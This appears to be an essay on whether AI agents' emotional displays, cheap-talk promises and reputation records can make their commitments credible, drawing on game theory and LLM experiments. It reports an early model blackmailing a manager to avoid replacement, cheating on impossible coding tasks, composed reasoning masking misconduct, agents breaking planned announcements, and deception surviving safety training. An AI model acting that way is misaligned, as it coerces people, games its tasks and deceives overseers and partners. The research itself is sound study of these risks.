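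AI can weaken a signal without destroying it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain that if AI halves everyone's effort, some difference remains between people who find the act easy and people who find it hard. The signal collapses when AI makes the act equally easy for both groups. They also cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher (2023), in which people found an apology less sincere if its sender had relied heavily on AI, but not if the sender had only used it to correct spelling and grammar.

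Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, measured how much a message reveals about its sender when AI helped write it. In their first study, 119 people imagined that a neighbourhood event they had organised with a friend called John had gone badly. Some read an apology from him, and others read a message in which he blamed them. Half of the readers also saw a label stating that he had written parts of the message with the help of AI. The researchers asked how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message, and combined the answers into a score. A score of 1 means that only a warm person would write it, and 0.5 means that both are equally likely to. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so an AI-assisted apology was as uninformative to these readers as "I will pay" is to agent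 B.

In a second study, 280 people rated how warm John seemed on a seven-point scale. The label lowered his rating from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked someone. It did not significantly change the rating when he bragged or blamed someone. Readers therefore seem to have treated the label as weakening the evidence about John rather than as a sign of bad character. When asked why he had used AI, most said he needed help finding the right words or was lazy, and few thought he did not care.

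ChatGPT wrote all the messages, including those without the label. The unlabelled apology was informative to readers only because they assumed that a person had put their own thought into it. Both studies used invented situations with a human sender, so they do not measure how people judge an apology from an AI agent acting for a firm. But readers who know that the sender is an AI agent can hardly assume that a person put thought into the apology.

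### Tying the display to the agent's behaviour

Defenders of emotional displays can reply that a developer could build the missing connection. Firm A's agent might have an internal guilt value that rises whenever the agent considers not paying. The same value could stop the agent from cheating and appear in its messages, so others would know when it was tempted. Díaz and Blatter's frowning robot works this way, because the same program produces both the frown and the attack.

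However, B sees only the display, and another developer could copy the expressions and leave out the part that prevents cheating. B therefore needs evidence about how the agent works before it can rely on the agent's expressions, and once B has that evidence, it may not need the expressions. They could still be useful as a quick indication of the agent's current state, but only if they are connected to that state, as a fuel gauge is connected to the tank.

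It may be possible to find emotion-like states inside an LLM and read them directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "guilty" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each about a character feeling that emotion. They then recorded the numbers the model computed internally as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged these numbers and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting pattern, called an emotion vector, marks the emotion in the model's internal activity.

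The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for example, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, though nothing else in the sentence changed. The researchers could also strengthen an emotion by adding its vector to the model's activity, or weaken it by subtracting the vector, a technique called steering. Steering changed what the model did, so the vectors influence its behavior as well as reflecting what it writes.

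A summary of the work by Anthropic (2026) describes two tests of misconduct. In one, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by another system. It could blackmail the manager responsible, and did in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. The released version rarely blackmails anyone. In the other test, the model had to write programs to meet requirements that no honest solution could satisfy. Strengthening "desperate" made it cheat more often.

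These results support part of the reply. An LLM can have internal states that affect its behaviour much as emotions do, and outsiders with the right access can measure them. Anthropic suggests monitoring a model for signs of desperation as an early warning of misconduct. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything, but Díaz and Blatter's argument does not require it to.

The same tests weaken the case for trusting an agent's emotional displays. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated and filled its text with capital letters and outbursts. When they increased "desperate", it cheated just as much, but in some cases its reasoning looked composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have missed the warning sign. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to hide its internal states without removing them.

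A measured state is also not a commitment. The theory requires something like guilt that reliably prevents an agent from breaking a promise, whereas the misconduct in these tests was blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. Emotion-like states can also have erratic effects. Moderately strengthening "anger" increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the manager's affair without waiting to see what he would do, and so lost its leverage. An angry person's threat, by contrast, deters others because they can expect her to carry it out if they defy her and to hold back if they give in.

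A reading of the vectors may also be a poor guide to what an agent will do later. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, and found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. When the model writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions. A reading taken while agent A writes "I would feel terrible if we let you down" might therefore reflect the sentence rather than any tendency to pay. Even an accurate reading would describe the agent only on that day, and firm A could change the agent's instructions before the end of the month. Firm B would also need access to the model's internal activity, or have to trust whoever took the reading, which raises the same issues as inspecting an agent's program.

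### When the observer is another AI agent

In the experiments with faces and apologies, people judged the displays, but the inspection deal has an AI agent on each side. Simulations give some idea of what might happen between artificial agents. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression* (Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) modelled a population in which agents judge one another's reputations partly by their emotional expressions. One of the researchers, Gratch (2025), reports in *Do Emotional Expressions Impact Cooperation?* that this helped most when agents sometimes made mistakes. A cooperative agent that defected by accident showed regret and was more likely to keep its good reputation.

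Some defectors in this model displayed cooperative emotions, but over time the others identified and punished them. The displays worked alongside a record of each agent's actions, so a faker's actions could give it away. Gratch adds that widespread insincerity would undermine cooperation. The researchers also gave the simulated agents a fixed rule for interpreting expressions. An LLM agent has no such rule unless its developer or principal supplies one, and it may react to emotional language in ways nobody intended.

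Anthropic's blackmail test gives a hint of how this could happen. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read desperate emails from the manager, before it had written any reply. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model represents other people's emotions with the same internal patterns it uses for its own part in a conversation. The test did not measure whether reading those emails changed the model's later choices. If emotional messages can influence agent B's decision to pay, an opportunist would have a reason to send them, and firm B would do better to instruct its agent to ignore them.

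## The view that an agent's own statements can be enough

If agent B could take agent A's word, A would not need a convincing face or a measurable sense of guilt. B might trust A's word because A has nothing to gain by misleading B, or because A's developer has trained A not to mislead others even when A would gain. Game theorists have worked out when a sender has no reason to lie, and recent experiments have measured how often LLM agents do what they announce.

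### When the sender has no reason to lie

In most dealings, the two sides' interests overlap but aren't identical. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of how much a sender can communicate in such cases. Suppose firms A and B share a warehouse, and A asks B to keep some space free. Only A knows how long it needs the space, and any length from 0 to 10 days is equally likely. B wants to keep the space free for exactly as long as A needs it, while A wants one extra day as a margin. Each firm is worse off the further the reservation is from the length it wants.

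If B believed exact figures, A would add a day to each one, so B can't rely on a claim of "four days". But A can credibly say whether it needs more or less than three days. B then reserves the midpoint of the range A reports, which is 1.5 days for a short need and 6.5 for a long one. If A needs exactly three days, it wants four, and both reservations are 2.5 days away from that. A prefers the 1.5 days if it needs less than three and the 6.5 if it needs more, so it does best by telling the truth.

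If A wants a margin of m days, the dividing line falls at 5 − 2m days. Once m reaches 2.5, A always claims a long need, so B learns nothing from the claim. If A wants no margin, the firms want the same thing, so B can believe the exact figure A gives.

Even when truthful talk is possible, it may not happen. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* notes that such games also have "babbling" equilibria. If B ignores whatever A writes, A has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if A's words are random, B is right to ignore them.

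### Promises in a stag hunt

A promise concerns what the sender will do rather than something it knows. Farrell and Rabin ask whether such a statement is self-committing, meaning the sender would want to carry it out if the receiver believed it, and whether it is self-signalling, meaning the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. In the inspection deal, "I will pay" fails both tests, because A does best not to pay even if B believes the promise, and A wants B to believe it whether or not A intends to pay.

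Now suppose the inspector's findings are worth 4 to each firm if they cover both production lines, and nothing otherwise. Each inspection still costs the firm that pays for it 3.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| A does not pay | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, a game about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In one equilibrium both pay, and in another neither does. A gets 1 if it does not pay, whatever B does. If A pays, it expects 2p − 2(1 − p), where p is the chance that B pays, so it should pay only if it puts that chance at 75% or more. Talk can help here. If B believes "I will pay" and therefore pays, A gets 2 by keeping its word and 1 by breaking it. If A does not intend to pay, it gains nothing from a false promise, because B's choice does not change its payoff.

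The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that some stag hunts lack this last feature. Suppose the findings on a single line are worth 0.5 to each firm. If only B pays, B ends with −1.5 and A with 1.5. If B pays, A still does best by paying too, since it then ends with 2 instead of 1.5. But even if A plans not to pay, it now gains 0.5 when B pays. A would therefore write "I will pay" whatever it planned, and B learns nothing from the message. B also needs more confidence than before, because paying is now worthwhile only if A is at least 83% likely to pay.

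Aumann's argument is strongest if A decides what to do before it speaks. If A decides after speaking and expects B to believe it, A does best to pay, so the promise can help bring about the result it describes. Farrell and Rabin take the objection seriously but still expect talk to help in a stag hunt. Researchers can study this timing more easily with LLM agents than with people, because they can have an agent write down its plan before it announces anything.

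### Honesty as a product of training

An agent that does not lie could make its statements informative even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that 60% of agents run on models that always state their real intentions, and that 80% of these agents intend to pay. The other honest agents say that they will not. The remaining 40% of agents always promise to pay and never do. Before any message, the chance that A will pay is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so paying is worth 0.96 to B and it should walk away. Once A writes "I will pay", the chance becomes

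0.48 / (0.48 + 0.40) ≈ 0.55.

Paying is now worth about 1.09, so B stays. The earlier calculation assumed that every agent would send the message, so the message changed nothing. Here it carries information because some agents that do not intend to pay refuse to say they will.

If a developer could produce such a model, the model would have an advantage over an honest human buyer. Thousands of firms could use the same model, and outsiders could test it far more thoroughly than they could test a person.

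An honest agent may still change its plan after making a promise. Training would have to teach it to treat that promise as a reason to follow through, even when its principal's instructions favour breaking it. Perrault and Wilder found that a new framing can change a model's cooperative behaviour, which suggests that such training may be hard.

### Announcements assigned by the experimenters

Two experiments used the same six games to measure how often LLM agents act differently from what they announced. Two of the games, the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, are prisoner's dilemmas for a group. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, and a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. With five diners, everyone ends with 3 if all order cheap and 2 if all order expensive, but a single diner who orders expensive gets 6.8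 and leaves the others with 1.8. In Public Goods, each player has five tokens and may put some into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally, so players get back less than one token for each token they contribute.

The Weakest Link is closer to a stag hunt. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own effort. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one player must give up a small gain to prevent a disaster for the rest. In the El Farol Bar game, players enjoy the bar only if fewer than half of them go. In the Tragedy of the Commons, a lake's fish population collapses if the players catch more than three fish each on average.

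Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play these games in groups of three to five players. Each model played a single round and did not choose its own announcement. The researchers told it in the prompt what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice and brief reasoning. They tested every distinct combination of announcements, asked five times in each situation, and took the most common answer as the model's choice.

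On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of situations. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B least often, at 29.4%. The models departed 72.9% of the time when doing so could benefit them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it could benefit them only by harming the group. They also sometimes gave up payoff to help the group, for example by catching fewer fish than announced when this would save the lake.

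Another model, GPT-5.1, then graded the reasoning behind 20,428 departures on a five-point scale. The lowest score meant that the reasoning did not mention the announcement, and the highest meant that it treated breaking the announcement as a strategy. For most models, most departures received low scores. Shi and colleagues conclude that the usual failure resembles pursuing payoff without reflection more than deliberate deception. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed that it was breaking its announcement without mentioning it.

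The overall figure for the nine models is slightly lower than the rate expected from a model that ignored its own announcements. Three of the games offer two options and three offer six, so such a model would depart from its announcement half the time in the two-option games and five times out of six in the others, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%. GPT-5's rate was 50% in the Diner's Dilemma and 83% in Public Goods, which would also be the result if a model always ordered the expensive dish and never contributed a token.

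Assigned announcements are poor evidence about promises, because neither a model nor a person promises anything by reading "you publicly announced that you will contribute four tokens". The researchers assigned the announcements so that all models would face identical situations, and they expect models that break assigned announcements to break their own as well. But a model might be more likely to keep a promise it chose to make.

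An agent may keep to its announcement for reasons other than integrity. Qwen3-30B never departed from its announcement in Public Goods, but in the Weakest Link it also missed most of the chances to profit from a departure without doing harm, so it may have been worse at working out the best move.

### Announcements that agents choose themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then chose its action in private. Afterwards, it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

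The table gives results for groups in which all five agents ran on the same model. The first figure is the share of announcements the agents broke. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaches that already appeared in the private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
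| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |

All three models' honesty varies from game to game. Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 0% in the Weakest Link to 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and the other two vary even more. B would therefore learn little from a general reputation for truthfulness unless it came from situations like B's own.

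The Weakest Link results fit the theory of cheap talk fairly well. A player that makes no effort in this game gets 0 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to work hard, and Aumann's objection does not apply. Claude agents announced their real effort every time and always earned the maximum of 5. GPT agents broke 57% of their announcements in the first round and Llama agents broke 72%, but both rates fell to around 10% by the last round.

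In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and of Public Goods, the two games that resemble the inspection deal, all three models broke between 89% and 100% of their announcements. Those rounds are the most relevant to A and B, who deal with each other only once. In later rounds, the agents knew how the others had behaved, and the prospect of further rounds may have discouraged cheating.

Some agents became more truthful without becoming more cooperative. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second. But their average payoff stayed at about 2, which is what each player gets when everyone orders the expensive dish. They were still ordering the expensive dish, but now they said so in their announcements instead of promising to order the cheap one. In Public Goods, GPT agents broke only 1% of their announcements by the ninth round,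 when they were contributing nothing. Claude agents also became more truthful in that game, but by the end they were contributing about two of their five tokens.

An honest refusal would still help B, which could walk away with 1 instead of paying and ending up with 0, but it would not produce the mutual inspection that both firms want.

Breaking an announcement can even benefit the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. GPT agents broke about as many by doing the reverse. The Llama agents earned an average of 2.99, compared with 2.00 for the GPT agents. Judged only by how often they broke their announcements, the Llama agents would rank among the least trustworthy in the experiment, although they cooperated in almost every round.

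### What a private plan can show

The large share of breaches that were already in the plans suggests premeditation but doesn't establish it. Shi and colleagues point out that a written plan is a model's output and may not reflect the computation behind the choice. Their prompts also showed each agent its plan again when it announced and when it acted, so the plan may have influenced the action as well as predicted it.

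Asking for a plan may even have encouraged deception. The prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which might suggest that the two could differ. The researchers also cite Poje and colleagues (2024), who found more strategic deception when models could deliberate in private.

GPT agents in the Volunteer's Dilemma were an exception. Only about 4% of their breaches were planned, so most of their announcements seem to have been sincere when they made them, and they changed their minds afterwards. A perfect lie detector, used when the agents made their announcements, would have missed almost all of these breaches. The breach rate also rose from 10% in the first round to about a third from the fourth round onwards.

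### When models treat announcements differently

Agents A and B may run on models from different developers, so Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. In the Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. GPT and Claude agents earned equal payoffs of about 2 when they played together, because both ordered the expensive dish.

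The researchers attribute the gaps to differences in how models interpret announcements. Llama behaves as if an announcement of the cheap dish were binding and orders the cheap dish in return, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

The payoffs suggest that Llama lost by ordering cheap while the others ordered expensive. An agent that orders cheap while four others order expensive gets −1.8, but it would get 2 if it ordered expensive too. Llama averaged 0.02 among Claude agents, which is what it would earn by ordering cheap in about half the rounds, and the Claude agents' average is also consistent with that.

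But it is less clear that Llama ordered the cheap dish because it believed the others. When all five agents ran on Llama, they told one another they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they can hardly have been following the announcements. A general tendency to cooperate would explain both results.

Other figures from the experiment are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. When Llama announced first among Claude agents, Llama's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. Even these rates are weak evidence of who followed whom, since an agent that always orders the expensive option will match anyone who announces it. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the gap reversed, with the Llama agents earning 2.85 more per round than the GPT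 agents.

Whatever the cause, B cannot assume that an agent on another model will treat "I will pay" as B would. A developer who tested a purchasing agent only against copies of itself could miss the problem. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents did well with one another, but a single Llama agent did badly in a group of other models. The gaps were much smaller in the Weakest Link, where being honest doesn't directly give another player money.

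### Messages that change behaviour

The experiments described so far always included announcements, so they cannot show what the agents would have done without them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* compares play with and without messages. The researchers used Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In 19,200 pairings, two copies of the same model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or one of two other games. In half the pairings, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every round.

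The main measure was how often an agent switched actions between rounds. Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. They also increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 58.6% to 82.1%, and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 42% to 72%. In the stag hunt, the share of cooperative choices rose from 70.6% to 89.1%.

The average effect conceals large differences between models. Without messages, about nine in ten Qwen agents and more than eight in ten Granite agents switched after every round, even in Harmony, a game where cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Much of the average reduction therefore comes from two models losing an odd habit of alternating. In a few cases where the prompt described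 the game as a social or team situation, messages made Gemma or Falcon switch more.

Reduced switching is not evidence of promise-keeping, because an agent that promises to cooperate and then defects in every round would count as perfectly steady. The reduction might not even depend on what the messages say. The researchers replayed parts of the games with different text in place of the latest message and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, while unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the unrelated sentences reduced switching slightly more than the real message did. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message did not reduce switching at all, so their steadier play must have come from something else, perhaps earlier messages or the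 effect of writing their own.

Still, all four models became more likely to switch when the prompt presented the unrelated sentences as a message from the partner. Their response to a message also depended on what the partner had just done. After the partner had cooperated, Falcon was about 40 percentage points more likely to switch if the message was about pursuing the partner's own highest score than if it was about mutual benefit. After the partner had defected, the wording made almost no difference.

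The increase in cooperation is harder to explain by the theory of cheap talk alone. In that theory, messages can influence players more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation rose by 23 points in the prisoner's dilemma and by 18 in the stag hunt. The agents already cooperated more in the stag hunt, which left less room for improvement. They also played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end, so even a selfish player had a reason to cooperate, because its partner could retaliate in the next round.

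### Why the experiments can all be right

Messages can increase cooperation even when many of the promises in them are false. Suppose that 40% of agents cooperate when they cannot talk, and that when they can, all of them promise to cooperate and 60% do. Messages have then raised cooperation by half, although 40% of the promises were false. Counting broken promises would therefore lead to a different conclusion about these agents than comparing how often they cooperate with and without messages.

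B needs to know how likely A is to pay once it has said that it will. In the inspection deal, B should stay if that chance is at least one half. The first rounds of *When Agents Lie* suggest that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 would fall well below that, at least under that experiment's conditions. The increase in cooperation among the small models suggests that words may work better among agents that deal with each other repeatedly, although nobody compared those agents' words with their actions.

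The models' instructions also matter, and in both experiments on broken announcements they were to maximise one's own outcome, with no mention of a duty to keep promises. A model might reasonably have treated the task as a game in which bluffing is allowed, as an honest person does at poker. It might behave differently as a purchasing agent whose principal wants to keep its business partners. Wei and colleagues found that one paragraph of policy changed how the larger models handled promises in an office chat. But firm A could write instructions much like those in the experiments, and B would not see them.

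### Whether honesty training helps

None of the three experiments compares the same model before and after honesty training, so they cannot show how much that training would reduce broken promises. They do show that whatever training these commercial models had received was not enough to prevent them. In the first round of Public Goods, every Claude agent made a different contribution from the one it had announced.

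Shi and colleagues cite two studies that give mixed evidence on whether training can reduce deception. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, to reduce deception in longer conversations. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that deception could survive safety training in models they had deliberately trained to deceive. Neither study concerns agents that make a public promise and would then profit by breaking it.

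A direct test would be to train a copy of a model to keep its word, then have both versions play the first round of a game such as the Diner's Dilemma. The test should include prompts that urge the agent to put its own payoff first, since firm A might use them. It should also measure cooperation separately from truthfulness, because a model could learn to keep its word by promising nothing. Even if the trained copy did well, B would have to find out whether agent A was running on it.

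## The view that reputation can replace the signal

Agent B doesn't need to know whether agent A is honest if firm A would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Reputation can make the loss larger than the gain. If other firms check firm A's past conduct before dealing with it, a good record is an asset that firm A loses by breaking its word.

### How future deals make a promise credible

Suppose the two firms have their production lines inspected every month, and after each deal there is a chance δ of another one. Each agent pays as long as the other has always paid. Once either fails to pay, they never cooperate again.

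If A always pays, it gets 2 in every round. If it cheats, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round. On average there will be 1/(1 − δ) rounds including the current one, and δ/(1 − δ) of them come later. A therefore does best to pay if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

If we multiply both sides by 1 − δ, this becomes

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ,

which holds when δ is at least one half. Even an opportunist would then pay, but only if both agents expect this pattern. If each expects the other never to pay, neither will, however likely another round is.

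The promise can also stop being believable if both agents know which deal is their last. If the last deal is in December, A has nothing to lose by cheating then. B expects this and won't pay, so in November there is no later cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, covers this problem as the chainstore paradox.

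### When partners change

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between two parties who keep meeting. Firms that rarely meet the same partner twice need indirect reciprocity, in which third parties reward or punish a firm for how it treated someone else.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a population whose members play a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner in each round. Each payoff is 1 less than in the inspection deal. If everyone can see everyone else's history and nobody can change names, full cooperation is possible as long as each player has at least an even chance of staying for another round, the same condition as before.

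The condition is stricter if some partners don't check. Suppose a share s of A's later partners check its record and refuse to deal with a cheat, while the rest pay without checking. An agent that always cheats gets 3 in the first round and an average of 3 − 2s in each later one, so honesty is better only if s × δ is at least one half. If 80% of partners check, δ must be at least 62.5%. If only half check, no chance of future business is high enough.

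A record that shows only that A did not pay is also ambiguous. A may have cheated an honest partner or withheld payment from a known cheat. If others punish A in both cases, A will hesitate to punish cheats, which weakens the threat that keeps everyone honest. Friedman and Resnick's rule for fixed names avoids this because a player who defects against a rule-breaker still counts as following the rule. But the record must then show whom A defected against and what that partner had done before. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that records reflecting what both sides did in a match can support more kinds of behaviour than records of a player's own actions alone.

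In the inspection deal, A can avoid some of this ambiguity by refusing to deal with a cheat. That doesn't help if A learns about B's past only after agreeing to pay.

Observers may also disagree about what happened. Theorists have identified eight rules for judging others, the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same judgements. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues (2018) showing that these rules can become unstable when observers see different things. A public record reduces this problem, though readers may still interpret the same entry differently.

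LLM agents can spread reputations by gossip. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) had self-interested LLM agents play a game in which one agent can give something up to help another that can never repay it. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, gossip sustained cooperation when agents read one another's messages before deciding. Reputation did poorly, however, in CoopEval, a benchmark that tests several ways to get LLM agents to cooperate. Gossip is also cheap talk, so an agent with something to gain could lie about a rival.

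### Cheap names and fake identities

All this assumes that A keeps its name. If A can freely return under a new name, it can cheat in every round, and each new partner will see a newcomer with a clean record.

The obvious defence is to distrust newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's version, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. If the population is large, mistakes are rare and 10% of players leave after each round, established players have to exploit newcomers about 58% of the time. An established player that cheats gains 1 now, but if it returns under a new name, it earns about 1.11 less in the next round than it would have under its old one. It has a 90% chance of staying for that round, so its expected loss is 1, which cancels the gain.

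The dues lower the average payoff only slightly, from 2 to about 1.95 per round, but the loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. An honest firm that wants only one inspection would expect slightly less than the 1 it gets by walking away, so it would not take part. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. For example, if everyone trusted newcomers but stopped cooperating altogether after a single defection, one mistake would end cooperation for the whole population.

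An entry fee for each name can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to stop a rich player from cheating and rejoining may keep poor players out.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to give each player a permanent name. An intermediary checks who each player is and certifies one name per player for each community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets it do this without learning the name. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature goes through to the letter inside. Players can still use ordinary names, but others will refuse to cooperate with anyone who does, since that player may be planning to start over under a new name. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one name per principal, and a firm might get around that by registering a new company.

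An agent can also improve its record by creating extra identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities to raise its own reputation score. Another agent then trusts it because the fake reviews hide any real warnings. This is easier for a software agent than for a human seller, since one program can write all the reviews.

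### When the agent behind the name changes

An agent can also change while keeping the same name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address what happens when an agent's code is replaced. If firm A moves its purchasing agent to a new model, the hundred promises that the old model kept stay on the agent's record.

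How much this matters depends on why B trusts the record. After the update, the record is much weaker evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but firm A would still lose as much by cheating. The threat of that loss protects B only against deliberate cheating by the firm. A new model might still drop a promise because a colleague told it not to bother, as in Wei and colleagues' office chats.

A firm may also sell its name. Friedman and Resnick mention research by Steven Tadelis on markets for names, which suggests that such a sale can be useful. An owner who plans to leave the market has a reason to stay honest to the end if a good record fetches a better price. But the buyer may want the record only to cheat someone with it.

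So it matters whether the record belongs to the model, the instance or the principal. A model's record would help B judge competence, but it would do little to discourage firm A from cheating, because every other firm using the model would share the damage. Firm A could escape an instance's record by deleting the instance. The most useful record would belong to firm A and state which model and version handled each deal. B would still have to trust firm A's word about the version, unless hardware in firm A's computers could attest to it.

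### Tying an agent to a responsible principal

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose several systems that could support such records. The most basic is an agent ID, which uniquely identifies an instance and can carry other information about it. It needs cryptographic protection so that another agent cannot copy it. An ID could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, so that A could not avoid blame by giving them the dishonest part of a task.

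Identity binding then connects the agent to a person or company. Someone has to authenticate firm A's identity and link it to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to car registration, which connects a car to a driver through its number plate. Firm A's name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only under certain conditions, for example if B takes legal action. This protects some of the privacy that people lose when they can't act anonymously, but the intermediary's files could leak.

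The ID can also carry certificates, such as an auditor's statement about which tools the agent can use. A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite Edelman (2009), which found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

Finally, someone has to record what the agent does. If A fails to pay, B could file an incident report with A's ID and the evidence. The system would have to filter out false reports, investigate the rest and pass the findings to whoever can act on them. B might have nothing useful to report without an ID, and might stay silent even with one. eBay's founder once had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because they feared retaliation.

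### Deposits and the temptation to cash in a good record

The repeated inspection deal has the same stakes every month, but a good record tends to attract bigger deals. Suppose A has built its reputation on ordinary deals and then gets one ten times as large. Cheating on that deal gains A 10 instead of 1, while each later deal it would lose is still worth 1. Paying is A's best choice only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which requires at least a 91% chance of another round.

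*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem. A better and longer record brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal. Suppose an agent handles orders worth 100, earns a fee of 5 and could steal 60, but starting again after the theft would cost it 10. Stealing then brings 50 at once, compared with 5 for honest work, so the reputation must be worth at least 45 in future income to keep the agent honest.

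A deposit can deter theft even by an agent that expects no future work. If the agent has to leave 46 with someone who keeps it after a theft, stealing brings only 4. Honest work brings slightly more, even if tying up the money costs the agent 2% of the deposit, or 0.92. But every honest agent bears that cost, and those without 46 to spare cannot take part. Someone also has to decide whether a theft took place. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to deposits because fees need no central authority to judge conduct.

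### What public registries contain so far

Developers have begun to build public registries for agents. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for three such registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. The identity registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a description of it. The reputation registry lets other accounts leave scores, and the third registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The identity and reputation registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. An agent's token identifies an account but does not show which person or company is responsible for it.

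Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no working version of the third registry on any of them. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes that registry as not yet meaningfully filled.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
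| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a real dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

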